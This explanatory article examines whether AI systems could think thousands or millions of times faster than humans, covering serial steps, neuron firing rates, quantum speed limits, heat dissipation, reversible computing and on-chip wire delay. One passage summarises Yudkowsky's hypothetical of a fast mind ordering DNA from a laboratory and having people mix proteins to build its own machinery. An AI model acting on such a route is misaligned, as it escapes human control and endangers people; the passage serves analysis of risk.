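# Physical speed limits of computing hardware and how fast AI systems could run

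## What it means for an AI system to run faster

An AI system is a program that runs on a physical system, called its substrate. Today the substrate is nearly always silicon chips, which contain billions of tiny electrical switches called transistors. A few transistors wired together make a gate, a circuit that turns one or two input bits into one output bit. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Each gate takes some time to change state, called its switching time, and its output takes more time to reach the next gate. Most processors coordinate these steps with a clock, a regular electrical pulse. The clock rate is the number of pulses per second, which is a few billion (a few gigahertz) for current chips.

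Nerve cells are far slower than that, but this difference alone doesn't show that future AI systems could think thousands or millions of times faster than humans. Many people have drawn that conclusion from it, and they may be right.

### The million-fold claim

The million-fold figure goes back at least to a 2008 chapter by the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He cited three gaps between brains and physical limits. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times per second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, half a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, releases about 15,000 attojoules of heat, roughly five million times the thermodynamic minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature. Yudkowsky concluded that physics would allow a brain to compute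 a million times as fast as a human one without shrinking it, cooling it, or using reversible or quantum computing. Such a mind would go through a subjective year every 31 seconds and a millennium in under nine hours.

This claim is only about what physics permits, not who could build such a system, when, or how they would power it. If the energy per operation stayed the same, running the brain a million times faster would increase its power use from 20 watts to 20 megawatts.

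A more recent version appears in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to that page, the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, "if not millions or billions". A footnote derives the lowest of these figures. Transistors switch billions of times per second, and the footnote assumes that the fastest neurons fire 100 times per second. If the work of one firing takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row, a machine doing a billion operations per second can do the work of a million firings per second, which is 10,000 times the neuron's rate.

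The figure of 1,000 is a guess, which the site presents as generous. It covers only the signal that a neuron's firing carries. The site acknowledges that scientists have no consensus on how many operations in a row it takes to work out whether a neuron should fire, but says a minimum well over 1,000 would be surprising.

### Three kinds of speed

"Faster" can mean that a system takes less time for each serial step, which is a step that needs the previous step's result before it can start. It can also mean higher throughput, which is the total work the system finishes per second across everything it is running. Or it can mean that more copies of the system are running. People often conflate these meanings, but only the first makes a long chain of reasoning finish sooner.

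If a calculation has 1,000 steps, each of which needs the previous step's result, a machine that spends one millisecond per step finishes it in one second. Making each step ten times faster cuts this to a tenth of a second. Running ten such calculations side by side at the original speed raises throughput tenfold, but each still takes one second. Splitting one calculation among ten copies of the machine doesn't shorten it either, because each step still has to wait for the one before it.

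Many tasks can be split among processors. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions on one processor, but 512 processors can add them in pairs, then add the partial sums in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) uses this kind of sum to explain the critical path, the longest chain of steps in a task that depend on one another. Extra processors help when the critical path is much shorter than the total work, but they can't finish the task in less time than the critical path takes. Sandberg's example of a task whose dependencies leave nothing to split up is calculating the orbits of three bodies that attract one another. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle a solver can fill many blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on the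 others. More processors therefore speed up a set of easy puzzles but not a single hard one, even when both need the same total computation.

In AI hardware, improving one kind of speed can worsen another. A language model produces text one token (a short word or part of a word) at a time. To reduce memory traffic, a chip usually loads the model's parameters once and applies them to a whole batch of users' requests. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) shows that larger batches reduce the energy used per token, up to a point, but lengthen the gap between one token and the next. That gap is a latency, the delay between asking for a result and getting it. An operator can therefore raise a machine's throughput while making it slower for every user.

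Speed does not measure the quality of an AI system's thinking. Yudkowsky's chapter quotes the writer Vernor Vinge, who asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of living as a dog.

The relevant measure for the claim is the speedup factor, which is how many times faster a system completes a serial task than a stated reference does, usually a human.

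### How fast people are

Neurons fire at very different rates. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates, mostly from the brain's energy budget, that an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 2 times per second. The recovery time after each firing caps the rate at between 250 and 1,000 per second. *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2016) reports direct measurements of the maximum rate in 92 neurons of an especially fast type, from brain tissue that surgeons had removed from patients, most of them with epilepsy. Under stronger and stronger currents, the neurons reached an average maximum of 338 firings per second over half a second, and the fastest reached 641.

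The footnote's result depends heavily on which of these numbers is used. Replacing 100 with 641 lowers the 10,000-fold advantage to about 1,600-fold. Using the average neuron's rate raises it to between 500,000-fold and 10-million-fold.

The speeds of nerve signals vary just as much. *The Speed of Neurons* (Rennie, 2010) gives 10 to 120 metres per second for fibres with an insulating sheath of myelin, and lower speeds for bare ones. Connections inside the brain seem to be much slower than fast myelinated fibres. For *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain* (2023), van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues stimulated one patch of cortex in 74 epilepsy patients and timed the response at another. Over long connections in adults, the signals travelled at about 3 to 6 metres per second, and even the quickest age group needed around 25 milliseconds. (The timing includes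 the response of the receiving cells, so the fibres themselves are somewhat faster.) *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow* (Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that most connections in 17 patients were slow and a few were very fast. Light in an optical fibre travels at about 210 million metres per second, roughly two million times the speed of a fast myelinated fibre and 35 to 70 million times the speed that van Blooijs and colleagues measured.

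The pace of human language is a more useful comparison for a language model than any of this. Olin-Ammentorp puts conversation at a median of about 200 words per minute. Brysbaert and Vantieghem (2023), in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, timed 94 Dutch speakers on several tasks. Olin-Ammentorp converts words to tokens at two tokens per word. English text often needs closer to four tokens for every three words, so the table gives figures for both ratios.

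| Activity | Words per minute | Words per second | Tokens per second, at 2 per word | Tokens per second, at 4 per 3 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud (Brysbaert and Vantieghem) | 160 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Talking (Brysbaert and Vantieghem) | 176–180 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| Conversation (Olin-Ammentorp) | 200 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| Silent reading (Brysbaert and Vantieghem) | 252 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 5.6 |

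Four to eight tokens per second is therefore a fair reference for human speed. The mechanics of speech do not seem to be the main limit, since silent reading is only about 40% faster than talking, and Olin-Ammentorp notes that people process information at a similar rate, on the order of ten bits per second, when they play video games or solve a Rubik's cube. The reference leaves out thinking that is never put into words.

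### Why clock rate over firing rate is not a speedup

The time a serial task takes is the number of serial steps multiplied by the time per step. The speedup factor is therefore

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{N_{\text{human}} \times t_{\text{human}}}{N_{\text{AI}} \times t_{\text{AI}}}$$

where N is the number of serial steps and t the time each one takes. Dividing a clock rate by a firing rate compares the two values of t and silently assumes that the two values of N are equal. They aren't, because one clock pulse does nothing like the work of one neuron firing.

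*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates these delays for the A100, an Nvidia AI chip with a clock speed of up to 1.41 GHz. Fetching data from the chip's nearest cache, a small fast memory, takes about 30 clock cycles, and fetching it from the next cache takes 200 to 350. A language model consists mainly of matrix multiplications, and each one takes the chip at least 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 cycles. One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical model has around 100 layers with two such multiplications each, which must run in order, so each token takes 20 milliseconds, or 28 million clock cycles, though newer hardware is faster.

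Suppose a person answers a question in one second, during which the brain takes 100 serial steps of ten milliseconds each. If the model needs 50 tokens for an equally good answer, it also takes one second. The speedup factor is then one, even though the clock rate is 14 million times the firing rate.

Erdil also concluded that discussions of AI's cognitive abilities should focus on throughput, such as total arithmetic operations per second. Throughput is a sensible measure of how much thinking all the world's AI systems do together, but it doesn't measure how long a chain of dependent steps takes, which is what the million-fold claim is about.

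### Whether serial speed has stalled

Another objection on LessWrong is that serial speed, though it is what matters, has more or less stopped improving. Intel was selling a 3 GHz processor in 2002. In 2012 the highest base clock rate on a production chip was 5.5 GHz, and enthusiasts could not reach 9 GHz even by cooling their chips with liquid nitrogen. If clock rates hardly increase, new hardware mostly adds parallel capacity, and a much larger future model would not perform serial steps any faster than its predecessors.

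The usual reply starts from the brain, which manages with a very slow clock because it does a huge number of things at once and very few in a row. For example, a sprinter can hear the starting gun and act on it in less than 150 milliseconds, according to The Conversation's *It feels instantaneous but how long does it really take to think*. Each synapse along the way takes at least half a millisecond, so the signal can pass through at most 300 in a row. Crossing between distant regions of the cortex takes 25 milliseconds, so the signal could do that only about six times. A commenter under Erdil's post similarly estimated that a 300-millisecond response allows just under 200 steps of a millisecond each.

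Clock rates have stopped rising, but this does little to limit a machine that has to take only 200 steps. At 1 GHz, it could spend 1,000 cycles on each step and finish in a fifth of a millisecond, about 1,000 times faster than the brain. Present chips also run AI systems far more slowly than their clock rates allow. By Erdil's figures, at the same clock rate, 200 multiplications at the 4.5-microsecond minimum would take 0.9 milliseconds per token instead of 20, if enough chips shared the work and lost no time passing results to each other.

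That last condition is demanding. The same commenter proposed giving every connection in a model its own multiplier circuit, and estimated that a 175-billion-parameter model would then need about 310,000 times the silicon of one Nvidia H100 chip. Someone replied that a brain-sized version, with 10¹⁵ multipliers on one flat chip, would be over a kilometre across. Light takes more than three microseconds to cross a kilometre, so a single clock couldn't synchronise the whole chip at much above 300 kilohertz. The commenter answered that designers would split the circuits over thousands of chips with separate clocks. That is true, but signals would still have to travel between chips.

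People are also wrong to stretch the reply into the claim that intelligence is simply parallel, so that a wide enough network can do anything in a few steps. Liu and colleagues argue that for some problems a network of fixed depth would have to be exponentially wide, and so useless in practice. Their argument rests on a widely held assumption of complexity theory and covers the general case, so particular instances may be easier. It fits how language models work, since one pass through a model has a fixed number of layers and the model gets more serial steps by writing out its reasoning token by token. People also get more serial steps by thinking for longer. A reaction to a starting gun may take 100 steps, but an hour of work on a proof has room for hundreds of thousands, many of which depend on earlier ones.

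### The order of the estimate

Testing a claim about AI speed therefore requires counting the serial steps on the task's critical path, for the algorithm the machine will actually run, and then estimating the time per step. Switching, signal travel and memory access each limit how short a step can be. Light covers only 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and memory access on the A100 takes hundreds of cycles even for data on the chip. Heat can lengthen the steps further, because a machine that cannot get rid of its heat has to run more slowly or spread its parts out, which lengthens the signal paths.

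A task may also have to wait for other things, such as an experiment, a delivery or a person's reply. Yudkowsky's chapter imagines a mind running a million times faster than a human's that designs proteins, emails the DNA sequences to a laboratory and has someone mix the products, as a first step towards building its own fast machinery. Yudkowsky guessed that this would take about a week, or some 19,000 years for the mind, nearly all of it spent waiting for laboratories and couriers.

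## Limits that apply to every substrate

Physics limits the speed of a computer in three ways, whatever its substrate. Changing state quickly takes energy, signals can't travel faster than light, and erasing information releases heat. The energy limit allows very high speeds. The limits from signal delay and heat matter more, and they conflict because short delays require a compact machine, which is hard to cool.

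### Energy

A computer makes progress by moving from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from it. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time t for such a move, and there are two standard formulas for it:

$$t \ge \frac{h}{4\,\Delta E}\ \ \text{(Mandelstam–Tamm)} \qquad\qquad t \ge \frac{h}{4E}\ \ \text{(Margolus–Levitin)}$$

Here h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds), E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy, and ΔE is the spread of its energy around that average. Both bounds hold at once, so the longer of the two times is the limit.

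Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved their bound in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, and *Spacetime foam* (2008) has a short version of the proof. Any quantum state is a combination of states with definite energies Eₙ, each with a weight pₙ. The weights add up to 1, and the lowest energy counts as zero. The overlap between the state at the start and the state after time t is

$$S(t) = \sum_n p_n\, e^{-iE_n t/\hbar}, \qquad \hbar = h/2\pi$$

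and the two states are fully distinguishable when S is zero. The real part of S is the sum of pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ). For any x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every term gives Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S. When S is zero its real and imaginary parts are both zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t can't be less than h/4E.

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* applies this to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. If all its mass counts as usable energy, E = mc² = 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the maximum rate is 4E/h, or 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

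That figure is a throughput. Dividing the energy among N gates makes each gate N times slower, so the total is the same for any arrangement. Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" holds about 10³¹ bits, each of which can flip only about 10¹⁹ times per second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the machine's ten centimetres, long enough for each bit to flip billions of times. Signal travel would therefore take up nearly all the running time of a serial calculation that kept involving the whole machine.

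Such a machine could not be made of ordinary matter. Almost all the energy of a normal computer is in the mass of its particles and is not used for computing, and using it would mean destroying the particles. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* puts the apparent temperature of the working machine at about a billion kelvin and compares the machine to a small piece of the Big Bang.

Whether energy alone caps computing speed is also less settled than the formulas suggest. Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009) reports Levitin's view that the quantum limit is an absolute law of nature, like the speed of light. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) described quantum systems whose clock speed becomes arbitrarily high relative to their energy as the number of steps grows. He concluded that a real cap needs further assumptions, such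 as limits on how densely a machine can store information and how fast it can send it. But most systems don't come near the bound. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) proves that only a narrow class of states can reach it, which excludes any system where noise gives every possible state some probability. According to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), quantum logic gates do reach it if E includes only the energy of the interactions that drive them, while biological information processing is much slower.

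The strength of chemical bonds limits practical machines long before any of this matters. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, puts the energy of a typical strong bond at 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. He argues that above about 10¹⁵ transitions per second, each switching part has more energy than its bonds can hold, and a molecular computer starts to break up. This is an order-of-magnitude figure; the Margolus–Levitin formula, taken literally, would allow 3.6 × 10¹⁵ transitions per second at that energy. Frank and Knight (1997), in *Ultimate Theoretical Models of Nanocomputers*, get 10¹⁵ for a single electron at one volt. Sandberg notes that reactions inside atomic nuclei take about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, but nobody knows whether nuclear matter could form stable structures that compute.

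Temperature sets a lower speed limit than bond strength does. In *Nanocomputer Systems Engineering*, Frank derives a maximum update rate per bit of 2kT ln 2/h, where k is Boltzmann's constant, h is Planck's constant and T is the temperature of the computing parts. At room temperature this is 8.7 terahertz, or 2,000 to 3,000 times the clock rate of current chips. A rate of 100 terahertz would require a temperature of about 3,500 kelvin, hot enough to melt most materials. Faster machines are still possible in principle if their moving parts, which may just be electrons or photons, are much hotter than the surrounding structure and well isolated from it.

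Even so, energy limits would allow machines to run much faster than brains. Suppose a machine needs 1,000 transitions in a row to do what a brain does in one ten-millisecond step. At 10¹⁵ transitions per second, it would finish in a trillionth of a second, ten billion times faster than the brain. At 8.7 terahertz, it would still be 87 million times faster.

### Light

Within a time t, one part of a machine can affect another only if they are no more than ct apart, where c is the speed of light. Sandberg notes that this distance is about 30 centimetres for a nanosecond and 300 nanometres for a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). If a reply must also arrive within that time, the maximum distance halves.

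So a machine that has to act as one unit must shrink as it speeds up. A machine that copied the brain's organisation, for example, would have to cut the 25-millisecond delay between distant regions of the cortex by the same factor as its other delays.

| Speedup factor | Time allowed for the 25-millisecond trip | Distance light covers in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 microseconds | 7.5 kilometres |
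| 1 million | 25 nanoseconds | 7.5 metres |
| 1 billion | 25 picoseconds | 7.5 millimetres |

This is why Yudkowsky could say that a million-fold speedup doesn't require shrinking the brain. The speed of light would allow a machine 15 centimetres across to run up to about 50 million times faster than the brain. For a billion-fold speedup, the machine could be no larger than a pea. These figures are upper limits because signals in real wires travel more slowly than light and often pass through several switches on the way.

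The amount of information such a small machine could hold depends on its storage density. Sandberg quotes an estimate of about 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre, based on the work of K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has designed machines that would be built atom by atom. At that density, a ball with a radius of 300 nanometres holds about 560 million bits, or 70 megabytes, which is the most memory a processor could reach within a femtosecond. A language model with 175 billion parameters, at one byte each, would fill a ball about 8 micrometres across, which light takes 27 femtoseconds to cross. If the speed of light were the only limit, a machine that size could take tens of trillions of steps per second, each using the whole model.

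Frank and Knight argue that beyond a certain size the best layout for a machine is a mesh, in which each processor exchanges signals directly only with its neighbours. Each processor should be about as wide as the distance a signal covers while the processor does some minimal amount of useful work. Faster switches therefore call for smaller processors, so a machine of fixed size contains more of them, and signals from the far side take more processor cycles to arrive. This delay does little harm when the work divides into independent parts, but a designer would want to keep a long chain of dependent steps inside one small region.

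### Heat

Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Rolf Landauer derived this minimum, now called the Landauer limit, in 1961. At room temperature it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Frank and Knight explain why erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy. The basic laws of physics are reversible, which means that two different states never lead to the same later state. So when a computer resets a bit to 0, whatever it was before, the old value can't disappear. It moves into the random motion of the surrounding atoms. The surroundings must now have twice as many possible states, one set for each value of the lost bit, and doubling the number of states of something at temperature T takes kT ln 2 of energy. Ordinary logic erases bits all the time. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 for three different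 pairs of inputs, so once the inputs are gone, the output doesn't determine which pair it was.

Refrigerating the computer doesn't lower this minimum, because it depends on the temperature of the place where the heat finally ends up. For a machine that radiates its heat directly into deep space, at 3 kelvin, the minimum falls to about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules. On Earth it stays near the room-temperature value.

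Real switches release far more energy than the limit. Frank and Knight calculated that an efficient commercial gate of 1997 released 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules each time it switched, about five million times the room-temperature limit. Yudkowsky's energy figure for a synapse happens to be the same. In *Engines of Parsimony*, Earley (2020) estimates that conventional computers release roughly 10⁸ times the limit, and attributes the excess to the demands of reliability and speed.

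Reliable switching takes energy because heat makes atoms and electrons jostle, which occasionally flips a switch by accident. If flipping a switch takes an energy E, the chance of this is roughly e^(−E/kT). At room temperature, that means about one error in 50 operations at 0.1 electronvolts, and about one in 6 × 10¹⁶ at one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). Even at one electronvolt, a chip with a billion switches, each working a billion times per second, would make about 16 errors per second. Conventional electronics also wastes the energy it uses to hold a bit. A gate stores a 1 as electric charge on a wire, and when the 1 becomes a 0, the gate drains the charge and all of its energy turns into heat.

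A machine's power is the energy per operation multiplied by the number of operations per second, so a machine that runs ten times faster with the same energy per operation needs ten times the power. If every atom in a kilogram of carbon erased one bit 10¹⁵ times per second, the bond limit, and each erasure used the minimum energy, the Landauer limit, the carbon would release 1.5 × 10²⁰ watts, more than 800 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

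The million-fold brain is a milder case, but it would still have to shed 20 megawatts of heat from a volume of about 1.3 litres. A sphere of that volume has a surface of about 580 square centimetres, so roughly 35 kilowatts would have to leave through each square centimetre. According to Frank and Knight, ordinary chip cooling removes at most about 100 watts per square centimetre, and a design by Drexler that runs coolant through finely branching channels could remove 10 kilowatts or more. If the cooling failed, the heat would be enough to bring 1.3 litres of water from body temperature to boiling in less than 20 milliseconds.

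Cooling a brain sped up a million-fold still seems physically possible, though it would be a very hard engineering problem. A commenter under *Brain Efficiency*, a LessWrong post by Jacob Cannell, considered water flowing at 100 metres per second through branching pipes with a total cross-section of 100 square centimetres. If the water warms from 0 to 100 °C on the way, it removes 400 megawatts. On the same assumptions, removing the 20 megawatts from a million-fold brain takes 48 litres of water per second and only about 5 square centimetres of pipe. This leaves out the pumping and the problem of getting heat from every part of the machine into the water.

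A brain running at 20 megawatts would use 175 kilowatt-hours in the 31 seconds of a subjective year, the same amount a normal brain uses in a calendar year. The difficulty is removing the heat, which is all released in half a minute and in one place.

### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

If each operation released much less heat, the cooling problem would shrink or vanish. By Yudkowsky's figures, a machine operating at the Landauer limit could use about four watts to run a million times faster than a brain.

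Cannell disagreed in the original 2022 post, arguing that brains are already efficient on several measures, including energy. Part of the argument is that if each reliable bit takes about one electronvolt, the practical minimum is around 50 times the Landauer limit. Cannell also holds that a synapse does the equivalent of an analog multiplication at about eight bits of precision, and that this takes at least 6,000 electronvolts. Yudkowsky's figure for a synapse is only about 16 times that minimum. Wiring raises the minimum further, because a signal loses energy along the whole length of a nerve fibre or metal wire.

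The main reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, accepts that such costs may be real but denies that they are thermodynamic:

- A reliable bit needs a large energy to hold it, but a machine can recover most of that energy afterwards. Only kT ln 2 has to become heat.
- Nothing forces a computer to multiply with graded signals. The minimum for a digital multiplication of two eight-bit numbers is less than 0.32 electronvolts.
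- Moving a bit has no minimum cost. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance for free.

Cannell replied that the post was about conventional computers, which turn all of that energy into heat, and that reversible computers might never be practical at room temperature. Under pressure from other commenters, Cannell agreed that "limits for conventional computation" would have been a better description.

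With that qualification, the two sides hardly disagree about physics. By Yudkowsky's figures, the Landauer limit is millions of times below the energy a brain uses, but no one has shown how to build a practical machine that gets most of the way to that limit. Running the equivalent of a brain a million times faster on conventional logic would therefore probably take megawatts.

But a less energy-efficient machine can still be faster. Another commenter pointed out that birds fly more miles per calorie than planes, but planes get from New York to London much sooner because they can burn far more fuel. Evolution had to build a brain that runs on 20 watts from food, while a data centre has no such restriction. Even if Cannell is right about the efficiency of brains, that would make a fast machine expensive to power and cool, but it wouldn't make it slow.

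### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that never erases anything can in principle go below it. The usual building block for such a computer is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. The first two inputs pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two. Because the first two inputs are preserved, applying the gate a second time restores the third.

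This leaves the machine with a growing number of intermediate results. Frank's paper explains how to clear them without erasing them. Once the machine has used a result, it runs backwards through the steps that produced it, which returns the memory to its original blank state. Researchers have demonstrated reversible logic in superconducting circuits and in ordinary transistors, among other systems.

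A reversible device produces less heat per step only if it takes each step more slowly. Frank and Knight write this as S = b/t, where S is the entropy the device produces per operation (in effect, its heat), t is the time the operation takes, and b is a constant for the technology, which they call its "badness". In an electronic circuit, this is because pushing a charge Q through a resistance R over a time t releases Q²R/t of heat. Doubling the time therefore halves the heat per operation, and since the device also does half as many operations per second, its power falls to a quarter.

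By their figures for the chips of the time, a conventional gate generated about a million bits of entropy per operation, while reversible gates from one commercial production process generated 43 bits per operation for every kilohertz of operating speed. At 23 megahertz, the reversible gate therefore generated about as much entropy per operation as the conventional one. At 1 megahertz it generated one twenty-third as much, and it would have had to slow to about 23 operations per second to reach the Landauer limit. Drexler's molecular mechanical designs aim for a smaller b, which would let gates run faster for the same entropy per operation.

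Reversible programs can also need more serial steps. Charles Bennett's earlier method of converting an ordinary program to a reversible one takes about as long as the original program but records the whole computation, so a long run needs an enormous memory. His later method needs much less memory but more time. Frank and Knight estimate that with the later method's most memory-saving setting, a program that takes one minute on a processor running 100 million instructions per second would take about a year. A program written to be reversible from the start can avoid much of this overhead, and some tasks, such as simulating reversible physics, are well suited to this approach.

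Disturbances from the environment prevent even a cleverer design from escaping the trade between speed and heat. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli imagined a computer made of perfectly elastic billiard balls that would run at full speed and lose no energy, but Bennett calculated that the faint gravity of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls within a few hundred collisions. *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (Earley, 2022) proves that the trade applies to any classical or quantum computer in contact with its environment. Thermal noise causes errors in such a computer, which has to correct them to keep going, and each correction expels entropy as heat. Very frequent corrections can suppress errors in a quantum system, but the Margolus–Levitin bound limits how often the machine can make them. Earley shows that heat per operation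 multiplied by time per operation can't fall below a constant, a limit with the same form as Frank and Knight's formula.

### The best rate for a machine of a given size

Heat has to leave through a machine's surface, while the parts that produce it fill its volume. In a conventional machine, every operation releases at least a fixed amount of heat, so the total number of operations per second can grow only with the surface area, or as r² for a ball of radius r. Beyond a certain size, making the machine thicker without adding surface area does not increase that rate.

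Reversible devices release less heat per step when they run more slowly, which lets a machine use its whole volume. Frank and Knight calculated how the total rate of computation grows with the machine's radius r. If n devices each run at frequency f, their total entropy production per second is nbf², where b is a constant. The number of devices grows as r³ and the cooling capacity as r², so f can grow only as r^(−1/2) and the total rate nf as r^(5/2). Earley proved that no machine can scale better than this. More generally, the limit is proportional to the square root of surface area times volume.

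If a machine becomes 100 times wider, a conventional design can do 10,000 times as many operations per second, and a reversible one 100,000 times as many. But each part of the reversible machine runs ten times slower, and each part of a conventional machine that is packed solid runs 100 times slower. The scaling that maximises throughput therefore makes each serial step longer. Earley describes one possible exception, a quantum machine that corrects itself so often that it could run a single chain of steps at its full rate. It would have to measure itself as one undivided object or keep its parts thermally isolated from one another, and Earley considers both unlikely.

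Earley's 2020 paper also analyses a molecular version, whose computing particles step forwards and backwards at random with a slight push forwards. The example is a ball with a radius of one metre that can radiate 500 watts per square metre and is packed with particles ten nanometres wide, each taking one step per second. This is enough power for about seven steps forwards for every three back, so each particle makes one step of net progress every 2.5 seconds. If the particles took a million steps per second instead, then by Earley's formula the same power would support a much weaker push. Each particle would make about 400 steps of net progress per second, only a thousand times as many as before.

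Spreading a machine out makes it easier to cool but lengthens its signal paths. Frank and Knight studied this trade-off for simulations on a three-dimensional grid, such as a weather model, where each cell's update depends on its neighbours' latest values. If the grid becomes 1,000 times wider and the machine can spread out without limit, each step takes at least ten times longer with conventional logic and about 5.6 times longer with the best reversible layout they found. Reversible logic helps more if the machine must stay compact, growing only in proportion to the grid, because each step then takes about 32 times longer instead of 1,000 times longer.

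Those calculations don't fully account for the slowdown from communication. Earley (2021), in *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers*, found that when molecular computers must interact or share resources, this slowdown undermines the r^(5/2) result. Two wandering particles that need to meet at the same step may take a very long time to do so. With careful design, such machines can still scale better than conventional ones, but in the worst case their total rate grows only with surface area.

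## Switching and signal delay in electronic circuits

A transistor in a current chip switches in about one picosecond, a trillionth of a second. Frank's room-temperature limit of 8.7 terahertz would allow one switch roughly every tenth of a picosecond, which is about ten times as fast. A processor's clock cycle usually lasts hundreds of picoseconds, so most of the gap between present computers and that limit comes from the way circuits combine transistors.

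### From a transistor to a clock cycle

A transistor has a control terminal, and the voltage on it determines whether current can flow between two other terminals. To switch the next transistor in a circuit, the first one has to fill that transistor's control terminal with charge. The time this takes is the intrinsic delay:

$$t = \frac{C V}{I}$$

Here C is the capacitance of the control terminal (the charge it holds per volt), V is the supply voltage, and I is the current through the first transistor.

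Hergenrother, in *Status, Challenges, and Frontiers of Silicon CMOS Technology*, put the intrinsic delay for processors of about 2003 at 1.5 picoseconds. The fastest of those processors ran at about 2 GHz, so a cycle lasted 500 picoseconds, about 300 times as long. One reason for the difference is that a gate usually has to charge the control terminals of several other gates and the wires that lead to them. Another is that a signal typically passes through about 20 gates in a row during each cycle, and the cycle has to be long enough for the slowest such chain on the chip.

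If 500 picoseconds are divided among 20 gates, each gate gets 25 picoseconds, about 17 times its intrinsic delay. The extra load, the wires and the allowance for slow chains account for the difference.

The overall ratio has hardly changed since. The current industry roadmap, reproduced in *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (2025), gives an intrinsic delay of 1.06 picoseconds for chips that entered production in 2025. An earlier edition, IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), forecast a clock rate of 3.5 GHz for the same year. That is 286 picoseconds per cycle, or 270 times the intrinsic delay. *Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications* (2017) uses a factor of 300 as a rule of thumb when comparing possible successors to the silicon transistor.

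Transistors have probably improved more than the drop from 1.5 to 1.06 picoseconds suggests. The roadmap's figure includes stray capacitance around the control terminal, which IEEE says is now larger than the capacitance that does the switching. Without the stray capacitance, the delay would be about half a picosecond.

Designers can shorten the clock cycle by pipelining, which puts fewer gates in each cycle. For example, they can split a chain of 20 gates into two groups of ten and place a small memory element, called a register, between them to hold the intermediate result. The clock can then run almost twice as fast, and a new calculation can enter the first group while the previous one is in the second. But each calculation still passes through all 20 gates, plus the extra register, so it takes slightly longer than before. Pipelining raises throughput without speeding up a chain of dependent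 steps, which is another reason not to treat clock rate as a measure of serial speed.

### Why signals on a chip are slower than light

In thick, low-resistance conductors such as the copper traces on a circuit board, a signal travels as an electromagnetic wave. Frank and Knight put its speed at about half that of light. Estimates of computer speed often assume that signals travel at or near the speed of light, which is roughly true of these conductors. The wires inside a chip are so thin that their resistance matters more. Charge spreads along them as heat spreads along a metal rod, so the voltage at the far end rises only gradually.

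The delay of such a wire follows from its resistance per millimetre, r, and its capacitance per millimetre, k. Charge on its way to a point at distance x has to pass through a resistance of rx. Multiplying that resistance by the capacitance of each short piece of wire, and adding up the pieces over the whole length L, gives the wire's time constant:

$$\tau = \int_0^L (r x)\, k\, dx = \tfrac{1}{2}\, r k L^2$$

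When a voltage is applied to one end of a wire, the far end reaches half its final voltage after about 0.38rkL², where r and k are the wire's resistance and capacitance per unit length and L is its length. Doubling the length doubles both the total resistance and the total capacitance, so the delay is four times as long.

Rado Danilak, chief executive of the processor company Tachyum, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Slower Metal Bogs Down SoC Performance* that one millimetre of wire now has a delay of 1,200 picoseconds, compared with about 100 picoseconds some 20 years earlier. If that is a plain wire with nothing to boost the signal, the delay grows with the square of the length, so two millimetres would take 4,800 picoseconds and a tenth of a millimetre would take 12.

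Chip designers exploit this by cutting long wires into short segments and placing a repeater between each pair, a small amplifying gate that receives the weakened signal and sends out a fresh one. If each repeater adds ten picoseconds, cutting Danilak's millimetre into ten segments gives ten wire delays of 12 picoseconds and nine repeater delays of ten, for a total of 210 picoseconds instead of 1,200. More repeaters would add about as much time as they saved. With repeaters at the best spacing, a wire's delay grows in proportion to its length rather than its square.

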